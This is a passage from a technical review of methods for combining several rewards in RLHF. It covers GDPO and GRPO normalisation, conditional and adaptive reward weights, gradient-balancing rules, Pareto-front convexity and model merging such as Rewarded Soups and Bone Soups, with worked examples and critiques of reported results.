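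*Certifiable Safe RLHF* states this condition as $\nu\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted violation and no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in absolute value. If rewards can be negative, their range is $2R_{\max}$ and $\nu$ has to be twice as large. The training runs used a moderate $\nu$ chosen without reference to $R_{\max}$, so the theorem may not cover them. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons, but the penalty may not be the only reason, since the model also had a new cost model. The limit still applies only to the average. The policy can also move back and forth across the limit because the penalty switches on and off there, although no multiplier builds up.

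Wachi and colleagues train first for helpfulness and then for safety, instead of for both at once, and use the helpful policy as the reference model in the second stage. At the exact optimum, training in stages gives the same result as joint training, whichever stage comes first, because the formula for the optimal policy has a separate factor for each reward. They report better helpfulness and harmlessness than *Safe RLHF* on Alpaca-7B. The method has no multiplier that could oscillate, but the developer still has to choose the strength of the second stage.

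Dai and colleagues object that KL penalties and the constrained PPO of Moskovitz and colleagues keep the policy too close to the starting model, even where the reward model is reliable. Their method instead gives the lowest possible value to any token that would be implausible in the reward model's training data and leaves other tokens' values unchanged. In experiments judged by a gold model, it prevented over-optimisation better than the methods they compared it with. With several reward models trained on different data, a token could be plausible in one model's data but implausible in another's. The developer would then have to decide whether to penalise the token for every reward or only for those whose models score it unreliably.

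## How can easy and hard rewards be kept in balance?

A reward whose scores vary widely has more influence on PPO's weighted sum than its weight suggests, and the imbalance can be large. Suppose two uncorrelated rewards have equal weights, and their standard deviations among answers to the same question are 1.5 and 0.3. The total then has a correlation of 0.98 with the first reward and 0.20 with the second, so ranking answers by the total is almost the same as ranking them by the first reward alone. For uncorrelated rewards, the correlation of component $k$ with the total is

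$$\frac{w_k\,\mathrm{sd}_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,\mathrm{sd}_j^2}},$$

where $\mathrm{sd}_k$ is the standard deviation of component $k$.

A rough estimate for the rewards of Wu and colleagues assumes an answer with ten sub-sentences and four sentences, and treats every segment as independent. If the starting model's acceptance rates are 51% for relevance and 75% for factuality, the summed relevance scores have a standard deviation of about 3.2 and the summed factuality scores about 1.7. After weighting, these become 0.95 and 0.87, which are close. Completeness would need a standard deviation of about 3 before weighting to match them. If the completeness model's confidence in its comparisons matches its accuracy of 71%, its standard deviation is a little under 1, and completeness has less than a third of the influence of either other reward.

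### Rescaling the rewards

The most direct remedy is to divide each component by its standard deviation. Standardising usually also means subtracting the mean, which is harmless when each answer gets one score, because every score falls by the same amount. When each sentence gets its own score, subtracting the mean changes the reward for adding a sentence. At the start of training, three in four sentences passed the factuality check, so the average score was about 0.5. After subtraction, a passing sentence gets +0.5 instead of +1 and a failing one gets −1.5 instead of −1, so adding an average sentence no longer increases the total reward. That may be a good way to discourage padding, but it changes the goal of training as well as the scale of the rewards.

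*Transforming and Combining Rewards* (2024) proposes a log-sigmoid transform,

$$u_k=\log\sigma\big(R_k-R_k^{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $R_k^{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The curve is nearly straight for scores far below the reference and flattens above it. Raising a score from two points below the reference to one point below adds 0.81, while raising it from two points above to three adds 0.08. The policy therefore gains more by repairing a weak quality than by polishing a strong one.

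For a reward model trained on pairs, $\sigma(R_k-R_k^{\text{ref}})$ is the estimated probability that the answer beats the reference on quality $k$. If the qualities are independent, the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the log probability that the answer beats the reference on all of them. This suits the completeness reward, and subtracting the reference score also gives it the fixed zero point it lacks. The transform doesn't help when a score is always +1 or −1, because any transform of two values only shifts and rescales them. One could instead use the logarithm of the classifier's probability that a sentence is sound, but that is never positive, so every extra sentence would lower the reward.

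Many PPO programs also standardise the combined advantage over the whole batch. This keeps the size of the updates steady, but it divides every component by the same number, so their relative sizes stay the same. GRPO divides the combined reward by a separate number for each prompt, which causes a different problem.

### GDPO

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two answers to one prompt and two rewards, each 0 or 1. In one case the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, so the totals are (0, 1). In another, the first still earns neither but the second earns both, so the totals are (0, 2). GRPO gives advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071 in both cases, although the second answer is better when it earns both rewards.

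Their method, GDPO, standardises each reward within the group before adding. For answer $j$ to prompt $i$,

$$A_k^{(i,j)}=\frac{r_k^{(i,j)}-\text{mean}_j\, r_k^{(i,j)}}{\text{std}_j\, r_k^{(i,j)}},\qquad A_{\text{sum}}^{(i,j)}=\sum_k w_k A_k^{(i,j)},\qquad \hat A^{(i,j)}=\frac{A_{\text{sum}}^{(i,j)}-\text{mean}_{\text{batch}}}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}+\epsilon}.$$

The first formula is computed over the answers to one prompt and the last over all answers in the batch, with a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero. GDPO then uses $\hat A$ in the clipped objective of GRPO. In the example, the totals (0, 1) still give ±0.7071 before the last step, but (0, 2) gives ±1.4142. The last step rescales both pairs but keeps their two-to-one ratio. It is meant to stop the advantages from growing as a developer adds rewards.

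Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO gives non-zero advantages to three answers that score (1, 1, 0) on the first reward and (0, 0, 1) on the second, so that each answer's rewards total 1. This is wrong when the rewards have equal weights, because the second reward is 1 minus the first, so the standardised scores are opposites and cancel. The following group is a better illustration. It has four answers to a mathematics problem, with one reward for correctness and one for brevity, and the advantages are shown before the batch step.

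| Answer | Correct | Short | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GDPO scores the correct answer higher because correctness is rarer than brevity in this group. A success on a binary reward gets about +1 when half the answers earn it, and nearly +4 when only one in sixteen does. This helps hard rewards as long as the policy sometimes earns them.

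Chen, van Krieken and colleagues describe another weakness of a shared denominator in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026). When two rewards oppose each other, their sum may hardly vary, and GRPO then divides by a very small number and magnifies the remaining noise. They trained a model to answer questions about images from a short list of extracted facts, with rewards for format, correct answers and short lists. Accuracy averaged 2% higher with GDPO than with GRPO.

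### How well GDPO works

In tool calling, a model must choose a software function and fill in its parameters in a prescribed format. Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four answers per question, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
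| 1.5B, GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

The gains shrink with the larger model, and on format they nearly disappear.

For mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The next table gives accuracy on AIME, a 30-problem competition, and, in brackets, the share of responses over the limit.

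| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

On AIME, both methods made all three models less accurate than before training, but the drop was smaller with GDPO. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten comparisons, tied in one and less accurate in four. In those four, the gap was less than one point, for instance 93.9% against 94.1% on MATH with the 7B model. GDPO produced fewer overlong responses in all fifteen comparisons. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and the paper doesn't report how much the mathematics results varied between training runs. The evidence that GDPO enforces the easy reward more strictly is therefore stronger than the evidence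 that it helps with the hard one.

The programming results are consistent with this interpretation. Training with GDPO on rewards for passing tests, brevity and running without errors led to fewer overlong responses and fewer bugs on all four benchmarks. The pass rate was higher on one benchmark, equal on one and slightly lower on two.

Other groups have since used GDPO as a baseline, and its advantage over GRPO evidently depends on the rewards and the model. Fang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model three times each with GDPO and GRPO. GDPO averaged 59.3% on five mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 60.7%, and GDPO's responses were about 11% shorter. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with a length reward that falls gradually as responses get longer. GDPO reached 42.6% on four benchmarks and GRPO reached 33.2%, even though GDPO's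 responses were much shorter.

### What carries over to PPO with a value model

GDPO compares answers within a group, and part of the argument for it applies only to GRPO. PPO subtracts the value model's prediction from the reward and doesn't divide by the spread of answers to one prompt. Total rewards of 1 and 2 therefore already give different advantages, and standardising over the batch keeps them in proportion. Answers that reach the same total in different ways are also less of a problem in PPO, at least with rewards like those of Wu and colleagues. A false date and an irrelevant clause may receive the same penalty, but it is applied at different tokens.

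The argument about scale does carry over to PPO, because it concerns the sum itself. A PPO counterpart of GDPO would use a separate value head for each reward, divide each component's advantages by their standard deviation over the batch, and add the results with the chosen weights. Standardising the advantages instead of the rewards also does not change the incentive to write extra sentences. This amounts to replacing each weight $w_k$ with $w_k/\mathrm{sd}_k$, where $\mathrm{sd}_k$ is now the standard deviation of the advantages and changes from batch to batch.

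These changing weights interact with the KL penalty. The optimal policy depends on each weight divided by $\beta$, so if a component's standard deviation halves during training, the component's weight doubles relative to the unchanged penalty. The policy may then move further from the reference model solely because of the rescaling. How much this matters in practice is an open question, because GDPO's published experiments have no value model.

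### Paying the easy reward only when the hard one is earned

A developer who cares more about correctness than length can lower the weight on length, but this may have little effect unless the reduction is large. Liu and colleagues tried it with the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. The share clearly rose only when the length weight was 0.25.

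They attribute this to one reward being harder than the other. A more specific explanation is the order in which the rewards rank answers. Let $w$ be the weight on length.

| Answer | Total with a plain length reward | Total if only correct answers earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | $1+w$ | $1+w$ |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | $w$ | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, the order is the same for every $w$ between 0 and 1, and only the gaps change. When every answer in a group is wrong, the policy can learn only to stop sooner on problems it can't yet solve.

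In the last column, the length reward depends on correctness. In general, reward $k$ counts only if another reward $l$ reaches a threshold $t$, and is set to zero otherwise. A group of wrong answers now provides no signal, so nothing pushes the policy to stop early. With this change, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. The share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%.

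GRPO gained less from the same change. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but its share of overlong responses rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Its accuracy fell by about one point on three of the other four benchmarks. Under the conditional reward, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong responses with both methods, so the weight again controlled how often responses ran too long.

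One could apply the same idea to long answers by rewarding relevance only in sentences that the factuality model accepts. Relevance scores run from −1 to +1, and rejected sentences would have to get −1 rather than 0. Otherwise, an irrelevant sub-sentence that would normally get −1 would get a higher score for also being false. By the earlier estimate, the factuality model also rejects about 20% of true sentences, and these would lose their relevance reward too. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where the correctness check is rarely wrong.

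### Weights that change during training

Lagrange multipliers, as in *Safe RLHF*, are one kind of adaptive weight. They require a target level for each constrained component, while the methods below adjust the weights without targets.

Lu and colleagues argue that training should move effort towards the objectives with the most room to improve, and that no fixed weights can reach every possible trade-off. They propose two methods and test them with Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The first method keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the whole combined reward by

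$$0.5+1.5\tanh(\Delta \text{HV}),$$

where $\Delta\text{HV}$ is the hypervolume that the latest checkpoint adds to the best combinations of scores found so far. A checkpoint that adds nothing halves the next reward, and one that adds a lot nearly doubles it.

This multiplier is the same for every answer in a batch, so it can't shift effort from one objective to another. It has no effect under standard GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. If Lu and colleagues used that version, the differences they report for GRPO measure noise. In one setting, average accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 and average length fell from 701 to 619 tokens. In another, accuracy barely changed and responses became 81 tokens longer.

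The second method does change the weights. With $g_i$ as the gradient of objective $i$, each update computes

$$w_i\leftarrow\frac{w_i\,e^{\tau I_i}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{\tau I_k}},\qquad I_i=g_i^{\top}\sum_k g_k,$$

where $\tau$ is a step size. The influence $I_i$ is the squared length of the objective's own gradient plus its inner products with the others. An objective gains weight if its gradient is long or if it helps the rest.

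An objective with high influence isn't necessarily the one that needs more weight. In the earlier two-parameter example of component drift, the early gradients were (5, 0) for relevance, (0, 2) for factuality and (−2, 1) for completeness. Their influences are 15, 6 and −3. Starting from equal weights with $\tau=0.02$, one update moves the weights to 0.39, 0.33 and 0.28. Relevance gains weight though it was already rising fastest, and completeness loses weight though it was falling. In the actual experiment, the weight on conciseness dropped to about 0.2 and accuracy gained most of what it lost, as one would hope once an easy objective has levelled off and its gradient has shrunk.

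With GRPO, adaptive weights gave an average accuracy of 0.836, a length of 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.980. Three fixed settings came within 0.006 of that accuracy but used 831 to 861 tokens. For this comparison, Lu and colleagues had removed the KL penalty, practically disabled clipping and changed the learning-rate schedule. In their first experiment, which used a constant learning rate, GRPO with fixed weights that favoured conciseness and clarity had already reached an accuracy of 0.837, a length of 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.970. Adaptive weights barely improved on that result. The same is partly true for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Adaptive weights raised its accuracy from at most 0.764 to 0.802, but fixed weights had reached 0.798 in the first experiment, with far shorter and clearer responses.

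Saturation-aware reweighting, from Wang, Chen and colleagues, starts with GDPO's standardised rewards and multiplies each weight by a measure of the room left:

$$\tilde w_k=w_k\,(1-s_k)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $s_k$ is the saturation ratio defined earlier, computed from the batch average. The exponent $\gamma$ (not the discount factor in PPO) sets the strength of the reweighting. At $\gamma=0$ the method is identical to GDPO. Suppose the length reward is at 95% of its range and correctness at 40%. With equal starting weights and $\gamma=0.75$, the weight on length falls to about 16% of the weight on correctness.

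This can change which answers the policy learns to imitate. An answer with an advantage of +1.5 for length and −0.5 for correctness has a positive total under GDPO. With the new weights the total is negative, so training makes the answer less probable. The sign changes at

$$\gamma^*=\frac{\ln(1.5/0.5)}{\ln(0.60/0.05)}\approx0.44.$$

In sampled tests with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, the method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. The largest gain was on AIME, from 11.5% to 16.5%. Each configuration was trained only once. The method also produced overlong responses more often than GDPO in 10 of the 15 comparisons, though the rate never exceeded 1.7%.

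A second experiment used two or three seeds per method and included several rivals from 2026. Accuracy is the average over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Basis for the weights | Accuracy | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | fixed | 33.2% ± 0.7 | 834 |
| GDPO | fixed | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 487 |
| DVAO | variance of each reward | 40.0% ± 2.2 | 508 |
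| GD²PO | agreement between advantages | 39.5% ± 0.8 | 478 |
| SAW | variability of each reward | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 855 |
| Saturation-aware, $\gamma=0.75$ | distance from the maximum | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 856 |

The new method and SAW produced responses of the same length, and the 2.5-point gap is small for so few seeds. The new method's lead over GDPO is clearer, but its responses were 76% longer than GDPO's, and a reasoning model usually solves more problems when it can write more. A version of GDPO that gave the length reward only for correct answers would be a fairer comparison. The exponent also needs tuning. A value of 0.75 was a compromise in this experiment, while 0.5 worked best in a separate study with the 3-billion-parameter model.

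### Balancing the gradients

A developer can also leave the rewards unchanged, compute one gradient per reward, and choose how to combine them. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm finds the weights $\alpha_i$, non-negative and adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient $\sum_i\alpha_i g_i$ as short as possible. A small step along this gradient raises every objective, unless the policy is at a point where no direction improves them all. But the method tends to give more weight to the shortest gradient, which often belongs to an objective with little room left to improve.

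*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides each gradient by a power $p$ of its length before solving the same problem. With two rewards and $p=1$, both scaled gradients have length 1 and the solution is their average. A variant, P-GAPO, adds the developer's preferences $\lambda_i$ as weights and moves along $\sum_i\lambda_i\,g_i/\|g_i\|$.

ORPG, from Fang and colleagues, makes a milder correction. It keeps a separate clipped objective for each of two rewards, with gradients of lengths $n_1$ and $n_2$ and directions $u_1$ and $u_2$. If their cosine $c$ is not negative, ORPG mixes the plain sum $s=g_1+g_2$ with a more even combination:

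$$z=(1-\kappa c)\,s+\kappa c\,\|s\|\frac{v}{\|v\|},\qquad v=\sqrt{n_1}\,u_1+\sqrt{n_2}\,u_2.$$

It then rescales $z$ to the length of $s$. The constant $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. If the cosine is negative, ORPG removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. When one reward has priority, ORPG corrects only the gradient of the secondary reward.

The table compares the methods on the gradients (10, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the earlier example of a long gradient dominating a sum. For a step of fixed length, it shows the rise in each component as a share of the rise from an equally long step along that component's own gradient.

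| Rule | Component with the long gradient | Component with the short gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 99.7% | 66% |
| ORPG with $\kappa=1$ | 99% | 72% |
| Gradient-adaptive, $p=1$ | 89% | 89% |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 60% | 100% |

The adaptive weights of Lu and colleagues would do the opposite. With influences of 106 and 7, they would give even more weight to the component that already dominates. These methods are all meant to balance the objectives, but they differ in whether a long gradient raises or lowers an objective's weight.

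Li and colleagues ran their method with PPO, so their results are the most directly relevant to Wu and colleagues' set-up. Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on helpfulness and harmlessness, and used only the last layer's gradients to save memory.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| *Safe RLHF* | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 |
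| Gradient-adaptive, $p=1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| Gradient-adaptive, $p=2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 |

The same models supplied both these scores and the training rewards. GPT-4o provided a more independent check on 129 ordinary and 83 adversarial prompts, and it also favoured $p=1$ over *Safe RLHF*. Li and colleagues suspect that *Safe RLHF* did poorly on harmlessness because the starting model already nearly met the limit, so the multiplier soon fell. P-GAPO beat a fixed weighted sum in most cases when the preferences were 0.4 and 0.6, but did slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8, so a fixed sum seems adequate when one quality clearly matters most.

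In a test on helpfulness and harmlessness, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and three training runs, ORPG scored 5.59 and 6.90 on learned scorers, compared with 5.17 and 6.44 for GDPO. ORPG's scores fell to 5.21 and 6.71 without its correction for gradients that agree, but only to 5.56 and 6.86 without its correction for gradients that conflict. The average cosine between the two gradients stayed positive through most of training, and ORPG had to remove opposing parts in only 6.5% of updates. Unequal gradient lengths therefore mattered more than conflict in this experiment. Relevance and completeness may well conflict more often, and ORPG's published rule covers only two rewards.

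In mathematics, ORPG reached 66.7% accuracy with 2,554 tokens per response, compared with 59.3% and 1,392 tokens for GDPO. But ORPG compared response lengths only among correct answers, while the baselines appear to have used the plain length reward. Liu and colleagues found that making the length reward conditional on correctness can by itself raise accuracy and lengthen responses, so ORPG's gradient rule may explain only part of the difference.

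### Noise and priorities

Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies the differences in a reward that hardly varies, even when those differences are noise. If the factuality model wrongly flags one of sixteen factual answers, that answer gets an advantage of −3.9, the same as the single overlong response in the earlier example. Chen and colleagues rely on the constant $\epsilon$ to handle nearly constant rewards, but it only helps when the differences are about as small as $\epsilon$ itself.

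GDPO partly limits the influence of a reward that nearly every answer earns. If 99% of answers earn it, about 85% of groups of sixteen have no failures, so the reward adds nothing to their advantages. The typical size of that component's advantages over the batch is then about 0.4, compared with 1 for a reward that half the answers earn. A PPO version that standardised over the batch would lose this protection, because it would restore the typical size to 1 and give each failure an advantage of about −10. A simple precaution is to measure each reward's standard deviation once, on the starting model's answers, and keep it fixed. This corrects the difference in scale between rewards without magnifying a reward as it saturates, and it keeps the ratio of each weight to $\beta$ constant.

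Adaptive weights can also override the developer's priorities. Wu and colleagues gave factuality more weight than relevance, but the saturation rule with $\gamma=1$ would reverse that order. At the end of their training, 51% of sub-sentences passed the relevance model and 82% of sentences passed the factuality model, so the rule would cut the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.15 and the factuality weight from 0.5 to 0.09. When Wu and colleagues raised the relevance weight to 0.4, answers became shorter and less complete, and the rule would shift the balance further towards relevance. The rule also can't assign a weight to completeness unless the developer caps the completeness score.

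Fixed weights don't express priorities reliably either, which weakens the objection. A weight of 0.3 per sub-sentence can outweigh one of 0.5 per sentence, and halving the weight on length changed almost nothing on mathematics tasks. A developer with a firm order of priorities can build it into the reward by making one component conditional on another, or into the update by protecting the primary gradient, as ORPG does. For a developer without a firm order, adaptive weights are a reasonable way to search for a good balance, provided the developer logs the effective weights and judges the result by scores that the weighting rule doesn't use.

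## Is a fixed weighted sum the right way to state the problem?

Lu and colleagues argue for changing the weights during training, partly because they claim that no fixed weights can reach every good trade-off. Four invented policies illustrate this claim.

| Policy | Relevance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| A, terse | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B, balanced | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C, exhaustive | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| D, careless | 0.40 | 0.40 |

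B beats D on both qualities, so there is no reason to choose D. Switching between any two of the other three improves one quality but worsens the other, so those three form the Pareto front of this set.

If relevance has a weight of $w$ and completeness a weight of $1-w$, B scores higher than A only when $w$ is below about 0.38, and higher than C only when $w$ is above 0.60. No value of $w$ satisfies both conditions, so A or C always has the highest weighted sum, although a reader might well prefer B.

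### The argument against fixed weights

Lu and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. With fixed weights, training looks for the policy with the highest weighted sum.
2. Outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line (a plane, if there are three qualities). The best policy is where the highest such line touches the set of attainable outcomes.
3. A straight line can't touch a point inside a dent in the edge of that set, which is where B lies.
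4. Networks that learn from sampled answers map parameters to average rewards in a highly non-linear way, so their fronts have dents.
5. Fixed weights therefore miss some Pareto-optimal policies, and changing the weights during training can help to reach them.

The geometry is correct, but a non-linear map doesn't have to produce a dent. Suppose a policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and behaves like A with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and like C otherwise. Its average relevance is $0.2+0.7p$ and its average completeness is $0.9-0.7p$. Both are non-linear in $\theta$, but the outcomes still lie on a straight line between C and A.

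### Why mixing removes the dent

A different conclusion follows if one considers every possible policy and not only those that a particular network can represent:

1. A policy's average reward for quality $k$ is $J_k(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)R_k(x,y)$, which is linear in the probabilities of the answers.
2. Any two policies can be mixed. For each question, toss a coin that lands heads with probability $q$, and let one policy write the whole answer on heads and the other on tails.
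3. The mixture's average rewards are $q$ times those of one policy plus $1-q$ times those of the other. The attainable outcomes therefore include the straight line between any two of them, which makes the set convex.
4. For every point on the front of a convex set, some non-negative weights give that point the highest weighted sum.

The proof of the last step starts from a Pareto-optimal point. The outcomes that beat it on every quality are unattainable and, like the attainable outcomes, form a convex set. Two convex sets that don't overlap can be separated by a line or plane, and the direction perpendicular to it gives the weights. No weight can be negative, because outcomes that are far better on that quality would then fall on the wrong side.

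In the example, choosing between A and C by a fair coin toss gives an average of 0.55 on both qualities, which beats B. B was on the front only because the table left out mixtures. A language model can produce the same mixture without a coin toss by averaging the two policies' probabilities for the next token, giving more weight to whichever policy was more likely to have written the text so far.

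The claim that fixed weights provably miss parts of the front therefore depends on the network or the training. A network may be unable to represent the mixture, and PPO may stop before it finds the optimum. If A, B and C were the only policies training could produce, no fixed weights would lead to B. Changing the weights during training could lead to B, but training would then have to stop there or keep adjusting the weights to return to it. The update rule of Lu and colleagues isn't designed to reach any particular trade-off.

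Their experiments don't provide evidence of dents either. They tried three sets of fixed weights, with 0.25 to 0.5 on accuracy, and report that changing weights led to policies better on every objective. But a policy that is better on every objective also has a higher weighted sum at any positive fixed weights, so the fixed-weight run had failed to find the optimum for its own weights.

Averages can also hide whether individual answers are balanced, which readers care about. Under the coin toss, every reader gets either a terse answer or an exhaustive one, never a balanced one. If each policy's answers all score the same as its average, B is the only policy whose answers never fall below 0.45 on either quality. A developer who wants balance within each answer has to change the reward, because no choice of weights expresses that preference. Adding the logarithms of the two scores would work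 here, giving −1.49 for B and −1.71 for both A and C. Zhou and colleagues list among their method's limitations the assumption that real preferences combine linearly.

### What the KL penalty adds

A weighted sum alone can end in a tie, as in the earlier example of helpfulness and harm. At $w=0.5$, A, C and every mixture of them score 0.55. The KL penalty is strictly convex in the answer probabilities, so it breaks such ties and leaves one optimal policy for each set of weights.

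Suppose that A, B and C are three kinds of answer, that the reference model gives each of them a third of the time, and that $\beta=0.1$. The closed-form optimum is then:

| Weight on relevance | A | B | C | Average relevance | Average completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17% | 15% | 68% | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 19% | 40% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 67% | 17% | 17% | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Changing the weight now moves the policy gradually from one kind of answer to another. At equal weights, the averages are slightly lower than those from the coin toss, because the policy must also trade these qualities against staying close to the reference model. Zhou and colleagues also treat closeness to the reference model as a quality in their comparisons, since a slightly higher reward may not be worth a much larger divergence.

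A mixture of two policies never diverges more than the average of their divergences, so the convexity argument still holds with divergence as an extra quality. A fixed weighted sum with a KL penalty can therefore, in principle, reach any trade-off between average rewards and divergence.

### One run for every choice of weights

A fixed weighted sum needs a separate PPO run for each setting of the weights. This is a practical problem for a developer who wants to let users choose the balance or doesn't yet know the right weights. Three weights that add up to 1, varied in steps of 0.1, give 66 settings. Wu and colleagues needed 15 hours for one run on two GPUs, so doing all 66 one after another would take 41 days.

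Rewarded Soups, a 2023 method by Ramé and colleagues, needs only one run per reward. All runs start from the same fine-tuned model, and each trains on one reward alone. To serve a user with preference weights $\mu_i$, the developer averages the networks' parameters:

$$\theta=\sum_i\mu_i\,\theta_i .$$

Interpolating between the weights of two networks produces a new network, whose rewards may lie above or below the straight line between the rewards of the originals. Choosing between the originals by coin flip gives expected rewards on that line. Interpolation can work because when two networks are fine-tuned from the same starting model, the networks between them often still perform well.

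The average can also miss the best network. *Bone Soups* gives an example with two parameters, $x$ and $y$:

$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2 .$$

The rewards have their maxima at (1, 1) and (3, −1), so Rewarded Soups with equal weights gives their midpoint, (2, 0). The average reward is highest at (2, −0.6), because the second reward is four times as sensitive to $y$. The average is −3.5 at (2, 0) and −2.6 at (2, −0.6).

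The method in *Bone Soups* trains each network on a mixture instead, with a weight $b$ on its main reward and the rest shared equally among the others. With $b=0.6$ and equal preferences, the merged parameters in the example are about (2, −0.58), almost exactly the optimum. Because each network has already seen a mixture, the preference weights have to be converted before merging. For $n$ rewards the coefficients are

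$$\lambda_i=\frac{\mu_i-c}{b-c},\qquad c=\frac{1-b}{n-1}.$$

Wu and colleagues' weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.27 for relevance, 0.45 for factuality and 0.27 for completeness. With $b=0.6$, the merged network would be 18% relevance network, 64% factuality network and 18% completeness network.

The conversion can also give negative coefficients. For a user who cares only about $r_1$ in the example, it gives 3 and −2, and the merged parameters are about (1, 0.06). Rewarded Soups would return the exact optimum, (1, 1). A theorem in *Merge and Guide*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, is consistent with this. For two simple quadratic rewards and $b=0.6$, it guarantees an advantage over Rewarded Soups only when the first preference weight is between about 0.14 and 0.86.

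### Merging on factuality, relevance and completeness

*Bone Soups* tested both kinds of merging on QA-FEEDBACK, with T5-large, PPO and the three reward models of Wu and colleagues. The table gives the hypervolume for each pair of qualities. The last column gives the number of points on each of the three fronts, in the same order as the pairs.

| Method | Factuality, relevance | Completeness, relevance | Factuality, completeness | Points |
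|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate PPO runs | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 2, 3, 2 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 11, 11, 10 |
| Mixed rewards, $b=0.6$ | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 11, 10, 9 |
| Mixed rewards, $b=0.7$ | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 10, 11, 10 |
| Mixed rewards, $b=0.8$ | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 11, 11, 10 |

The fronts have very different numbers of points, so the hypervolume figures don't show that merging beats separate PPO runs. Policies A and C together have a hypervolume of 0.32, measured from zero. Adding their equal mixture raises this to 0.44, although neither A nor C has improved. *Bone Soups* also compares the fronts in plots, where merging with mixed rewards comes close to separate runs for factuality and relevance and does better than them for the other two pairs of rewards.

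The comparison between the two kinds of merging is fairer. With $b=0.6$, training on mixed rewards raised the hypervolume by 25%, 5% and 18%, and it stayed ahead of Rewarded Soups across three random seeds. Using mixed rewards matters more than choosing the exact mixture, since eight randomly chosen sets of mixtures also beat Rewarded Soups on all three pairs. Converting the coefficients also matters, because when the researchers merged the same networks using the preference weights directly, the result was worse than Rewarded Soups for factuality and completeness.

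Part of the lead may come from better training of the individual networks. A run on factuality alone moved away from the reference model faster than runs on mixtures, so it sooner reached the divergence limit at which training stopped. The networks trained mainly on factuality achieved higher factuality than the one trained only on factuality. *Bone Soups* suggests that using several reward models can partly correct the errors of each. The method also moves the merged parameters a further 10% to 50% away from the starting model, which Rewarded Soups does not do.

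The merged networks mostly responded to the preference weights as intended. With $b=0.6$, the order of both rewards matched the order of the weights in 100%, 98% and 93% of comparisons between settings. Rewarded Soups did slightly better, with 100%, 100% and 98%. As in the original experiment, the same reward models were used for both training and scoring. GPT-4 also favoured mixed rewards in a comparison on factuality and relevance, but no person checked the answers.

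### Guiding the merged model as it writes

*Merge and Guide* adds a second stage, in which a value model adjusts the merged policy's choice of each token. The combined method, MAGE, picks the token with the highest value of

$$\pi_{\text{merged}}(a_t\mid s_t)\,\exp\big(\eta\,V(s_t,a_t)\big),$$

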